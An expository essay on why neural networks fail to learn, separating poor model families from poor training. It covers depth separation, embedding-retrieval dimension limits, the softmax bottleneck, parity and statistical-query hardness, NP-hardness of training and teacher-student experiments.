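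The theorem also puts no limit on the weights. A yes-or-no label jumps at its boundary, and a ReLU network can only approximate that jump with a steep slope. Rising from 0 to 1 across a strip of width 0.001 requires a slope of 1,000, and narrower strips require steeper slopes. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a mathematically correct construction can be unusable in practice.

The theorem also applies only within the region for which one chose the network. Suppose the exclusive-or formula receives a third bit, so that t can reach 3. The output should then be −1, because three is odd, but the formula gives 1 − 6 + 8 = 3. Adding the next unit of the zigzag, −4σ(t − 2), corrects this case, but the new formula fails when four bits are 1. A design that accepts strings of any length needs a separate argument for longer strings, so researchers who prove results about parity in transformers,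 the networks behind current language models, specify the role of input length.

Finally, the theorem does not show how to find the parameters. The exclusive-or network whose training got stuck in 1985 had enough hidden units to represent the function.

### A sawtooth that favors depth

One hidden layer is enough in principle, so the argument for deeper networks has to be about size. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) gives an explicit task on which shallow networks need exponentially more units than deep ones. The proof constructs a deep network that performs the task and shows that no shallow network of comparable size can.

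The construction starts from a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two layers compute it as σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)). Feeding the output into another copy doubles the number of peaks, because the first copy covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, once rising and once falling. A chain of k copies gives a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) peaks. Telgarsky's task has n = 2^k evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. The sawtooth equals the label at every point, so a network with 2k layers of at most two units each classifies every point correctly.

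The impossibility argument counts straight pieces. When a network adds two piecewise linear functions, the numbers of pieces at most add up. When it feeds one into another, they can multiply. A ReLU has two pieces, so a network with l layers of m units computes a function with at most p = (2m)^l pieces. Such a function crosses ½ at most 2p − 1 times, which means that the predicted label stays constant on each of at most 2p intervals. Intervals with only one or two points account for at most 4p points in all. The other points, at least n − 4p of them, lie in intervals with three or more alternating labels, and a constant prediction gets at least a third of those wrong. The error is therefore at least

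(n − 4p)/(3n),

which is 1/6 when p is n/8 and higher when p is smaller.

For k = 33 there are about 8.6 billion points. The deep network needs at most 132 units in 66 layers to classify them all correctly, while a network with two layers of 16,384 units each misclassifies at least a sixth of them. Reusing the same weights at every step reduces the deep network to three distinct units applied 33 times.

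Later versions of the theorem are stronger. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Telgarsky's 2016 lower bound also covers boosted decision trees and certain convolutional networks. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) uses sawtooth labels that networks of depth 2n and width 2 compute exactly, and proves that networks of polynomial size and depth below √n can't predict them noticeably better than guessing. Whether gradient descent would find the deep solution is a separate question.

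How much the result favors depth depends on how size is measured. The sawtooth has slopes of 2^k, as Telgarsky acknowledged. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures networks by the magnitude of their weights instead of the number of units. By that measure, the size needed for the sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of copies at any depth, so depth brings little or no benefit. The example also requires high precision. With k = 33, neighboring points differ by 1/2^33, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so many of the points would be indistinguishable. The theorem proves that a shallow family of moderate size is poor for this task, but not that many practical tasks resemble it.

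### Which documents can a query vector single out?

A search system based on embeddings turns each document into a vector of d numbers in advance. When a query arrives, a network called the query encoder turns it into another vector of d numbers, and the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. These dot products are the scores, and they form a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. Because each score is a sum of d products, the table has rank at most d, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. If no table of rank at most d gives the relevant documents the highest scores in every row, no encoder of that dimension can do so, however large it is or however long it trains.

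If documents are vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, they sit on a circle, and a query returns the ones nearest to it in angle. The top two are always neighbors on the circle, so of the 4,950 pairs among 100 documents, at most 100 can be a query's top two.

If each query has at most k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to give relevant documents positive scores and all others negative ones, no matter how many documents there are. For pairs, that means five dimensions. The construction, which Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) trace to 1985 in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, gives each document its own number t and the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(2k)). The query vector contains the coefficients of a polynomial, so its dot product with a document's vector is the polynomial's value at t. A polynomial of degree 2k can change sign 2k times, enough to be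 positive at any k chosen documents and negative at all the others. When every set of k documents must be retrievable and there are at least 3k + 1 documents, fewer than 2k + 1 dimensions cannot work with a threshold of zero.

This construction again depends on extreme precision. For pairs among a million documents, it guarantees a gap between the scores and zero of only about 4 × 10^−26, while 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10^−7 apart. A practical system needs a margin. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, required every relevant document to outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length 1. Take two different sets of k documents, S and T, with document i only in S and document j only in T. The query vector for S must score i above j by 2γ, and the one for T must score j above i by 2γ. Two document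 vectors are at most 2 apart, so these two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. If every set of k documents among n has its own query vector, comparing volumes shows that

(number of sets of k documents among n) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions for k = 2, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. According to Weller and colleagues, most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. But the bound assumes that every set of k documents is the right answer to some query, and users ask for far fewer sets than that. Bangachev and colleagues proved that, for n documents, a dimension proportional to k·log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to get within a constant factor of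 the best possible margin. Because the dimension grows only with the logarithm of n, about 1,000 dimensions can serve billions of documents when each query has few relevant ones.

### Optimizing the vectors on the test answers

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit experimentally by dropping the encoder and optimizing every query and document vector directly on the test answers. This left no text to interpret and no new queries to handle, so a failure could not be due to a weak encoder or a lack of data. Each query had two relevant documents, and the researchers added documents until the optimization no longer got every query right. With 100 documents, getting every query right took more than 18 dimensions. They fitted a cubic curve to the results and estimated the limit at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They concluded that even ideal vectors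 would not be enough at web scale.

The polynomial construction contradicts that conclusion unless one requires a margin, which the experiment didn't. The experiment had ruled out most parts of training as an explanation, but the search itself could still have failed. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 240 documents and two losses. With InfoNCE, the loss Weller and colleagues had used, they too needed a dimension that rose with the number of documents. With a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question, the optimization succeeded at about five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents.

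The likely reason is a mismatch between the surrogate loss and the goal, as with the line and the disc. When a query has two relevant documents, the form of InfoNCE that Bangachev and colleagues analyze can't approach zero, and it penalizes unequal scores for the two documents even though either order is correct. The sigmoid loss has no such conflict, and if its total is below log 2, every document is on the correct side of the threshold. Weller and colleagues suggest that InfoNCE needs more dimensions because it favors the widest margin, but in Bangachev and colleagues' runs, the sigmoid loss produced wider margins than InfoNCE.

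### What the LIMIT test found

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short texts, each listing what a named person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has two correct answers, and together the queries cover nearly all pairs among 46 of the texts. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct texts among their first 100 results. In a version with only those 46 texts, the best embedding model still found fewer than 60% of the correct texts with its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 texts and 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

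Although scores rose with the dimension, as they would if dimension were the obstacle, freely optimized vectors had solved the 46-text version in 12 dimensions, and the models had up to 4,096. Weller and colleagues also trained one encoder on the test queries. Its top two results then contained 85.5% of the correct texts with 32 dimensions and 96.5% with 1,024. When it was trained on similar queries that weren't in the test, even its top ten results contained at most 2.8% of the correct texts. That encoder's family therefore contains parameters that handle the test queries well, but ordinary training didn't find them.

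Wikum and colleagues found the same gap on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and computed the best query vector they could for each query separately. This search is convex because requiring one fixed document to outscore another is a linear inequality in the query vector. On nearly all the datasets, these query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with 768-dimensional document vectors from a small model. Trained encoders rarely exceeded 50%. On LIMIT, one encoder learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved 6.8% of the relevant documents for new queries. A model that represents each text by several vectors, trained on the same queries, retrieved 99.8%. Changing the design can evidently help training generalize even when nobody has shown that the old family was poor.

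Wikum and colleagues computed each query vector separately, which amounts to using a lookup table. Their results therefore show that the document vectors are not the obstacle, but leave open whether an encoder of reasonable size can compute the right query vectors from the text. To prove that common training methods can fail to find a good encoder even when one exists, they constructed a retrieval task that a small network solves perfectly with the zigzag formula for parity. Any learner that uses the training data only through averages needs exponentially many of them to do noticeably better than chance on this task, although a learner that uses individual examples can solve it quickly with linear algebra. They acknowledge that the task is artificial.

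*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, classifies 500 failed retrievals by hand and attributes 40.2% of them to vectors with too few dimensions. It also reports that when vectors were truncated, hard queries needed 256 dimensions, while easy ones needed 32. But truncation is only one way to produce vectors of a given length, so the failure of truncated vectors doesn't show that other vectors of the same length would fail.

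For some patterns of relevance, the limit of single vectors is beyond dispute. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of patterns, indexed by a number m, for which a single vector per text needs a dimension exponential in m, while several vectors per text need a total size of only about m⁶. Since 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when each query has k relevant documents, these patterns must include queries whose number of relevant documents also grows exponentially in m, whereas each query in LIMIT has only two.

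### The output layer of a language model

The last layer of a language model has the same form as retrieval by embeddings. The network turns the text so far into a vector h of d numbers, and each token in the vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector w. The token's score is the dot product of h and w. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

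In 2017 Zhilin Yang and colleagues argued that this design creates a "softmax bottleneck". The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus a number that depends only on the context. These logarithms form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The scores alone have rank at most d, and subtracting one number from each row raises the rank by at most 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, no parameters can reproduce it exactly. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the true table could have a rank of up to 100,000, against 4,097 for the model's. Yang and colleagues proposed averaging several softmax outputs, so that the rank bound no longer applies, because the logarithm of an average is not linear in the scores.

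The argument depends on the true table having a high rank, which nobody can check directly because the true probabilities are unknown. It also gives no lower bound on the loss. A table of rank 4,097 may be very close to one of rank 100,000, in which case the best-in-family loss would be only slightly above the noise floor.

If d = 1, a token whose w lies strictly between the smallest and largest can never be the most probable, because the token with the largest w scores highest whenever h is positive and the one with the smallest w scores highest whenever h is negative. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) collects classical results on higher dimensions. In three dimensions, any arrangement of five or more tokens includes a pair that can't share the top score with all the others below. In d dimensions, placing the token vectors along the curve (t, t², …, t^d) lets every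 group of up to d/2 tokens share the top score. With 4,096 dimensions, these groups can have up to 2,048 tokens, so the limit matters mainly in contexts with very many equally good continuations. A trained model may have a worse arrangement than this, but that would be a poor fit.

The narrow layer could also slow or misdirect training, even if the family contained a good model. For each context, the error signal at the output has one entry per token, equal to that token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token came next. Back-propagation multiplies each entry by that token's vector and adds the results, so the layers below receive only d numbers. Errors that cancel out in this sum have no effect on those layers, although they still change the token vectors. Widening the layer would ease both this training problem and the limit on what the family can represent, so an improvement wouldn't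 be enough to tell which one was responsible.

### One success, many failures

For every family G, a trained model's true error is never below opt(G), the best-in-family error. Each training run therefore gives an upper limit on opt(G) but no lower limit, as the free-vector experiments illustrate.

One success is enough to show that a family is adequate. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 fresh examples. By a standard bound, its true error exceeds the measured 1% by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of test examples. With 95% confidence, the true error is at most 2.2%, and so is opt(G). If 1,000 runs all end with an error of 30%, however, opt(G) could still be anywhere from zero to 30%. Such failures may make it more plausible that the family is poor if the training method usually succeeds on similar problems known to have solutions, but they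 do not prove it.

A success also proves only what the test covered. A network that computes parity on 20-bit strings may fail on 40-bit strings, and a good result from a wide network doesn't show that a narrower one would work.

A failed search proves that a family cannot represent a concept if the search method is guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists. Linear programming has this guarantee for perfect linear separators. When it finds none, it can return a multiplier for each requirement such that adding the multiplied requirements gives a contradiction. For exclusive-or, written as y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for each of the four cases, the multipliers can all be 1, and the sum is 0 ≥ 4.

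## Why does training miss a good model that the family contains?

Unlike linear programming on separable data, neural network training is not guaranteed to find a good setting, and it can fail for several unrelated reasons. The sample may be too small to identify a good setting, or the search may stall before reaching one. The gradient may depend so little on the target that it gives the search no useful direction. In some cases, no known algorithm can find a good setting efficiently.

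### Too many members fit the sample

The VC dimension of a family, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest v for which the family can label some set of v points in all 2^v ways. Centered circles have a VC dimension of 1, because no such circle contains the outer of two points but not the inner one. Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but every set of four points has a labeling that no line produces, such as exclusive-or on the corners of a square. Linear separators with d inputs have a VC dimension of d + 1.

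With 999 inputs, v is 1,000. Suppose examples are drawn uniformly from 1,000 points that the family can label in every way, and coin tosses decide the true labels. The family then contains the concept whatever the tosses turn out to be. After n random examples, each point is still unseen with probability about e^(−n/1000). The sample gives no information about the unseen points, so every learner gets half of them wrong on average. After 500 examples, about 606 points are unseen and the expected error is 30%. About 2^606 labelings fit the sample perfectly, and nearly all of them are wrong on close to 30% of the points. Lowering the expected error to 1% takes about 3,900 examples.

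In the realizable case, a number of examples proportional to (v/ε)·log(1/ε), plus a smaller term for the confidence level, is always enough for any member of the family that fits the whole sample to have an error of at most ε. This guarantee covers even the worst possible distribution, and for large neural networks it usually requires far more examples than anyone has. Jiao and colleagues review bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. These bounds can be meaningful even when a network has more parameters than examples.

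Training can fail even when there is enough data to identify the right model. Suppose each example has 30 bits and is labeled by whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of those bits is odd or even. There are about a billion possible subsets, and each wrong one matches the label of a random example half the time. After 50 examples, the chance that even one wrong subset still fits them all is about one in a million. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, then finds the right subset almost instantly, but gradient-based training has great trouble with the same task.

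### Minima, plateaus and narrow valleys

Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it uses only local information. It can end in a local minimum, as it did with the exclusive-or network in 1985, or on a plateau, where all the slopes are close to zero. For example, a ReLU whose input is negative on every training example outputs zero on all of them, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss.

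*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes an extreme plateau. The target function computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a known staircase function with 55 steps. A model of the same form can represent this target exactly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere because a small change in the weights leaves the output on the same step. Smoothing the staircase made training slow, and some runs failed completely. The best results came from keeping the staircase for the output but updating the weights as if it were a straight line with a slope of 1. This changed the training method but not the model family, so the failure was a poor fit.

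Even a loss with a single minimum can take too long to minimize. An example is gradient descent on the loss ½(10,000u² + w²). If the step size exceeds 0.0002, u grows. With a step size of 0.0001, each step reduces w by only 0.01%, so reducing it to 1% of its initial value takes about 46,000 steps. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 10,000, is called the condition number. When it is high, the loss surface has long, narrow valleys.

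Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to take the heights of a jagged curve at 100 points and return where the curve bent and by how much. One linear layer can do this exactly, and the loss is convex, so it has no bad minima. Training still converged very slowly and was inaccurate at the bends. They proved that the problem's condition number, which affects how many steps gradient descent needs, grows at least as fast as n^3.5 with the number of points n. A convolutional layer, which applies the same three weights at every position, reduced this to the order of n^3. Rescaling the inputs as well made the number of steps independent of n. A deeper and wider network did not solve the problem, since the original layer could already represent the solution.

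Poor starting weights can also make training miss a good model. If all hidden units in a layer start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradients and remain identical, so 100 units can do no more than one. Random starting weights prevent this, but they also need the right scale. If every layer halves the signal, 50 layers shrink it by a factor of about 10^15.

Theorists can prove that training succeeds for some combinations of network, task and starting point. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that gradient descent brings a simplified one-layer transformer to the lowest possible loss on several tasks, such as averaging the inputs at certain fixed positions. The excess loss falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. Their proof assumes unlimited Gaussian data and a transformer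 that weights the inputs by position alone.

### Gradients that hardly depend on the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on hidden parities. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs for d input bits, more than enough to represent every parity. As d grew, accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

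The explanation comes from looking at how the gradient depends on the target. Write p(x) for the network's output, h(x) for the parity, with values +1 and −1, and gⱼ(x) for the slope of p(x) with respect to parameter j. With the squared loss ½(p − h)², the slope of the average loss is

E[p·gⱼ] − E[h·gⱼ],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the target, and it measures the correlation between the parity and gⱼ.

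Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is another parity, which is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. No function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions. The squares of E[h·gⱼ], summed over all 2^d parities h, come to at most E[gⱼ²], so for a randomly chosen parity the average square is at most E[gⱼ²]/2^d. Adding these bounds over all parameters gives a mean square of at most G²/2^d for the part of the gradient that depends on the target, where G² is the sum of all the E[gⱼ²].

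For 30 bits, this part has a typical size of at most G/32,768. An average over B random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√B, so each step needs about a billion examples to reduce the error to the size of this part. At 100 bits, this part is smaller than 10^−15 times G, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for any differentiable network, so adding layers or units does not help unless it makes G exponentially large.

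More informative labels can help training find a good solution. In another of their experiments, the input was a set of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each image and another combined the scores, an architecture that could represent a good solution. When they trained both networks together on the final label alone, the system learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line as a label, training found a good solution within 2,500 steps for every k they tried.

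### What statistical-query bounds add

The variance bound applies to one setting of the parameters at a time, but a training run goes through many settings, each of which depends on earlier gradients. Statistical-query lower bounds cover the whole run. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner has no access to individual examples. It submits a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ.

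By the same sum of squares, at most 1/τ² of the parities can shift that average by more than τ. For the others, the same number is a valid answer, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates out of 2^d. With 60 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, finding the subset takes on the order of a trillion queries, however cleverly the learner chooses them. Gradient descent with approximate gradients fits this query model because each slope is an average over the distribution. The bound depends on no unproved assumption about computation.

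The argument from nearly identical average gradients does not apply to learners that use examples one at a time. The slope on a single example is (p(x) − h(x))·gⱼ(x), which reveals the label whenever gⱼ(x) is not zero, and a few dozen labels are enough to find the parity by Gaussian elimination. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) warns that nearly identical average gradients do not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectured that gradient descent could learn random parities from a carefully chosen starting point. Theorists have since designed networks that learn parities from small batches because their training steps emulate another algorithm, as Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learning High-Degree Parities*. The starting weights of these networks in effect contain a program for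 solving the task, which ordinary random weights do not.

### One fixed parity and two starting points

A statistical-query learner that already knows the target needs no queries, so the lower bound does not apply to a single fixed parity. Abbe and colleagues found that gradient descent can still fail to learn one such parity, the parity of all d bits, depending on the starting weights.

A two-layer ReLU network with enough units learns this parity perfectly in one step of full gradient descent if its first-layer weights start at random values of +1 and −1. The number of units it needs grows only polynomially with d. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, each hidden unit receives a sum that depends only on how many bits differ from its weights. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity of the input, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. Each unit's output therefore has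 a correlation with the target on the order of 1/√d, and training can combine many such units.

With Gaussian starting weights, each bit changes the sum by a different amount, and the correlation becomes exponentially small. Abbe and colleagues proved that the network's accuracy exceeds 50% by only an exponentially small amount after any polynomial number of steps. The proof assumes slightly noisy gradients and the correlation loss, which is minus the product of label and output. Their experiments with the hinge loss and four-layer networks gave similar results. At 50 bits, training still partly worked after small random changes to the ±1 weights. The network did not learn when the changes were larger, when a share of the weights was set to zero, or when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

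Starting the weights at ±1 works for parities of all the input bits or all but a few, but not for parities in general. When the hidden subset and the set of remaining bits both grow with the number of input bits, d, gradient descent with large batches and limited precision fails from any starting distribution that treats the input bits alike.

### Deep solutions that shallow networks cannot approach

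In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Eran Malach and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a deep network can learn targets like the sawtooth labels only if shallow networks can approximate those targets at least weakly, meaning noticeably better than guessing.

Gradient descent can start improving a randomly initialized network only if the target correlates with some of the network's slopes gⱼ. A weighted sum of those slopes would then predict the target slightly better than chance, and shallow networks can approximate such a sum. So if no shallow network of reasonable size predicts the target better than chance, the deep network's initial gradient contains almost no information about the target. This is the case for the sawtooth targets, so gradient descent cannot learn them efficiently, even in a deep network that can represent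 them exactly.

This limits what we can learn from the classic examples about the practical benefits of depth. The worse shallow networks provably do on a target, the less likely training is to find the deep network that fits it. The theorem does not rule out targets on which a shallow network reaches, say, 60% accuracy and a trained deep network does much better.

### Training a three-node network is NP-complete

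In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered all possible algorithms, not just gradient descent, for training a network with n inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold unit as output. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether the network has weights that classify a given set of examples perfectly. An efficient algorithm for this problem would therefore yield efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

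The core of the proof is a reduction from set splitting, which asks whether n people can be divided into two teams so that no committee on a given list falls entirely within one team. Each person gets one input. The point with all inputs at zero is labeled positive, each point with a 1 for only one person is labeled negative, and each point with a 1 for every member of one committee is labeled positive. Suppose first that the output is positive only when both hidden units are on. Each single-person point must then switch off at least one hidden unit, and that person joins the unit's team.

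A unit is on at the zero point, so its offset b is positive. If the unit is off for a person, that person's weight is below −b. If all members of a committee were on the same team, their combined weights would make the unit's score negative at the committee's point, and the network would misclassify that point. Weights that fit every example therefore give a valid split. Conversely, a valid split gives weights that fit every example if each unit uses −1 for its own team, n for everyone else, and an offset of ½. A few extra examples extend the proof to output units with free weights.

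The theorem concerns the worst-case difficulty of finding a perfect fit with a network of exactly this size. A larger family can make a similar problem easy. For example, if the output is positive exactly when the two hidden units agree, the rule is the sign of a product of two linear scores. Linear programming can then quickly find a perfect fit using products of inputs as features, although the result is generally not a three-node network.

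Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, prove a hardness result that is harder to classify. They study a simplified one-layer transformer that predicts the next state of a random sequence of zeros and ones. Treating combinations of its parameters as free variables makes the loss convex and gives a formula for the optimum. Finding parameters of the original layer that produce this optimum is NP-hard in general, which they also interpret as a limit on what the layer can represent. Failing to find such parameters would be a poor fit if they exist, but the family would be poor if they don't. By their formulas, for inputs of length 10 the optimum has 660 values but the layer has only 121 relevant parameters, so for most sets of values no suitable setting exists.

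Cryptography gives hardness results that hold whatever form of predictor the learner returns. With public-key encryption, anyone can create unlimited labeled examples by encrypting random bits, with the encrypted message as the input and the bit as the label. A small circuit can decrypt the messages using the secret key, and a modest-sized network can represent that circuit with the key built into its weights. The family therefore contains a perfect predictor, but an efficient learner that did noticeably better than guessing would break the encryption. Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this argument in 1989 for threshold networks with a small, fixed number of layers, assuming that problems such as factoring are hard. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov later extended it to intersections of halfspaces, which need only one hidden layer, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard.

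### Which results survive the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c > 0. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes only 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) time, apart from a polynomial factor. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a separate refutation, with an algorithm that also counts the solutions.

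The improvement over exponential time is tiny at realistic sizes. For a million variables, log log n/√log n is about 0.7 with natural logarithms, before any constant factor. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the solvers already used in practice.

Blum and Rivest's theorem still holds without ETH, because NP-completeness does not depend on it. The theorem rules out efficient training algorithms if P ≠ NP, which was still an open question on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Without ETH, however, the theorem no longer suggests that training takes fully exponential time. The statistical-query bounds and the results of Abbe and Malach and their colleagues also still hold, because they concern particular kinds of learner and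 don't assume that 3-SAT is hard.

Results that used ETH to give a precise running time are no longer supported. In 2022, for example, Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier showed that, assuming ETH, known brute-force methods for training two-layer ReLU networks are essentially the best possible as the number of inputs grows. That conclusion may still be true. Their paper also contains a weaker hardness result under a separate assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which the failure of ETH does not refute.

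The cryptographic results depend on other problems:

- **Factoring.** Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers efficiently, so results based on factoring apply only to learners on ordinary computers. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, mentions many rumors of attacks on encryption in current use but has no specific information about any.
- **Structured lattices.** Aaronson reports that Anthropic's quantum attack solves Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured versions of Learning With Errors, in time only slightly above polynomial. Hardness results based on these problems no longer rule out fast quantum learners.
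- **Unstructured lattices.** These still appear to be hard, which preserves the results of Klivans and Sherstov. Hu's faster algorithm applies only when the noise is smaller than any fixed power of n or the modulus is larger than any fixed power of n, and it still takes more than polynomial time.

The methods behind the ETH refutation may also affect cryptography directly. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under his direction. The derivation translates structured LWE with binary secrets into a network of logical constraints, then applies a theorem from the refutation. If that theorem holds and the noise is small enough, the attack takes subexponential time. Smart does not present it as a practical attack, and it would not contradict hardness results that rule out only polynomial-time learners.

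### Are the reachable models just a smaller family?

One could object that a poor fit is just a case of a poor family. For a given training procedure, data supply and computing budget, we can define the reachable family as all the predictors that training has a reasonable chance of returning. If none of them computes the hidden parity, then the reachable family is poor, even though other settings of the same network would work.

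This description is mathematically valid, because opt(G) is defined for any set of predictors, but it hides what needs to change. Different starting weights turned failure into perfect accuracy on the parity of all the bits, as did intermediate labels on the three images and a different update rule on the staircase. None of these changes would help a straight line mark off a disc, because that task needs another shape or another input. Larger networks complicate the comparison, since extra units can both make training easier and allow the network to represent more.

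The reachable family is also hard to determine in advance. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to memorize the edges of a graph with many separate paths leading out from one root. The model then had to produce the whole path from the root to a given endpoint. Choosing the first branch seems to require tracing the path backward through every edge, and learning such a chain of lookups without intermediate labels should take time exponential in its length. The transformers still learned to find paths not seen in training, even on very large graphs. They had represented the nodes as points whose positions reflected distances along the graph, which reduced the long chain to roughly one step. An argument that training must fail can therefore rest on a wrong assumption about how the model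 will represent the problem.

The two descriptions are hardest to tell apart in the encryption example. If the encryption is secure, no change to the starting weights, loss or update rule will let an efficient learner find the good predictor from examples alone. But someone with the secret key can write the correct weights into the same network by hand.

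## Which experiments on neural networks have separated the two?

Like the holder of the secret key, an experimenter can know a good setting of the network before training starts, and this doesn't require encryption. Experimenters fix the weights of one network, the teacher, use it to label random inputs, and train a second network, the student, on those labels. If the student has the same design and at least as many hidden units, its family contains a perfect predictor, so any error left after training comes from poor fit. With real data, experimenters don't start with a perfect predictor, but they can prove poor fit by finding a member of the family that does better than the trained network.

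### Students that could copy their teacher

In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) used a random network with one hidden layer of 60 ReLUs to label random inputs of 150 numbers. They then trained networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units on those labels. All four could represent the labeling network exactly, but the larger ones converged much faster.

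Livni and colleagues also explained why very wide networks are easy to fit. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, its outputs on those examples are normally linearly independent when the hidden weights are random. Some choice of output weights then reproduces every label, and finding it is a convex problem, so training doesn't need to change the hidden weights. They point out that a network this large will overfit, so the argument explains a low training loss but not a low error on new inputs.

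Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, removed the sample from the experiment. When the inputs are Gaussian, the average squared loss of such a student has an exact formula, so they ran gradient descent on the true loss and had no estimation error. Their teacher added up k ReLUs whose weight vectors were perpendicular to each other. For each pair of sizes, they started 1,000 runs from random weights and counted how many ended in a bad local minimum:

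| Teacher units | Student of the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0 |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0 |

For each run counted, a computer-assisted proof established that a true local minimum lay within two millionths of the end point, so these runs were not just slow. In the example with six units, five student units nearly match one teacher unit each, while the sixth points largely away from the remaining teacher unit. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) sorts such minima into families by how many student units point the wrong way. The loss at the six-unit minimum is only 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for the best constant prediction, so the stuck student still explains about 97.5% of the variation in the teacher's output.

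*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units for which bad local minima exist at every student width from three upward. This refutes, for teachers in general, Safran and Shamir's conjecture that a sufficiently wide student might have no bad minima. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. The result doesn't cover the teachers in the table, whose weight vectors are all perpendicular to one another, because a plane has room for only two such vectors. It also doesn't show how often training ends in a bad minimum.

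Zimmermann and colleagues also found that adding a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output removes these minima. Since a ReLU is max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, the direct connection can correct any mismatch in the z/2 parts, and the hidden units only have to match the |z|/2 parts. With the connection, a student at least as wide as the teacher has no bad local minimum with non-negative output weights, provided the teacher's weight vectors lie in one plane and its output weights are positive. The student could already represent the three-unit teacher without the connection, so the connection improves only the search.

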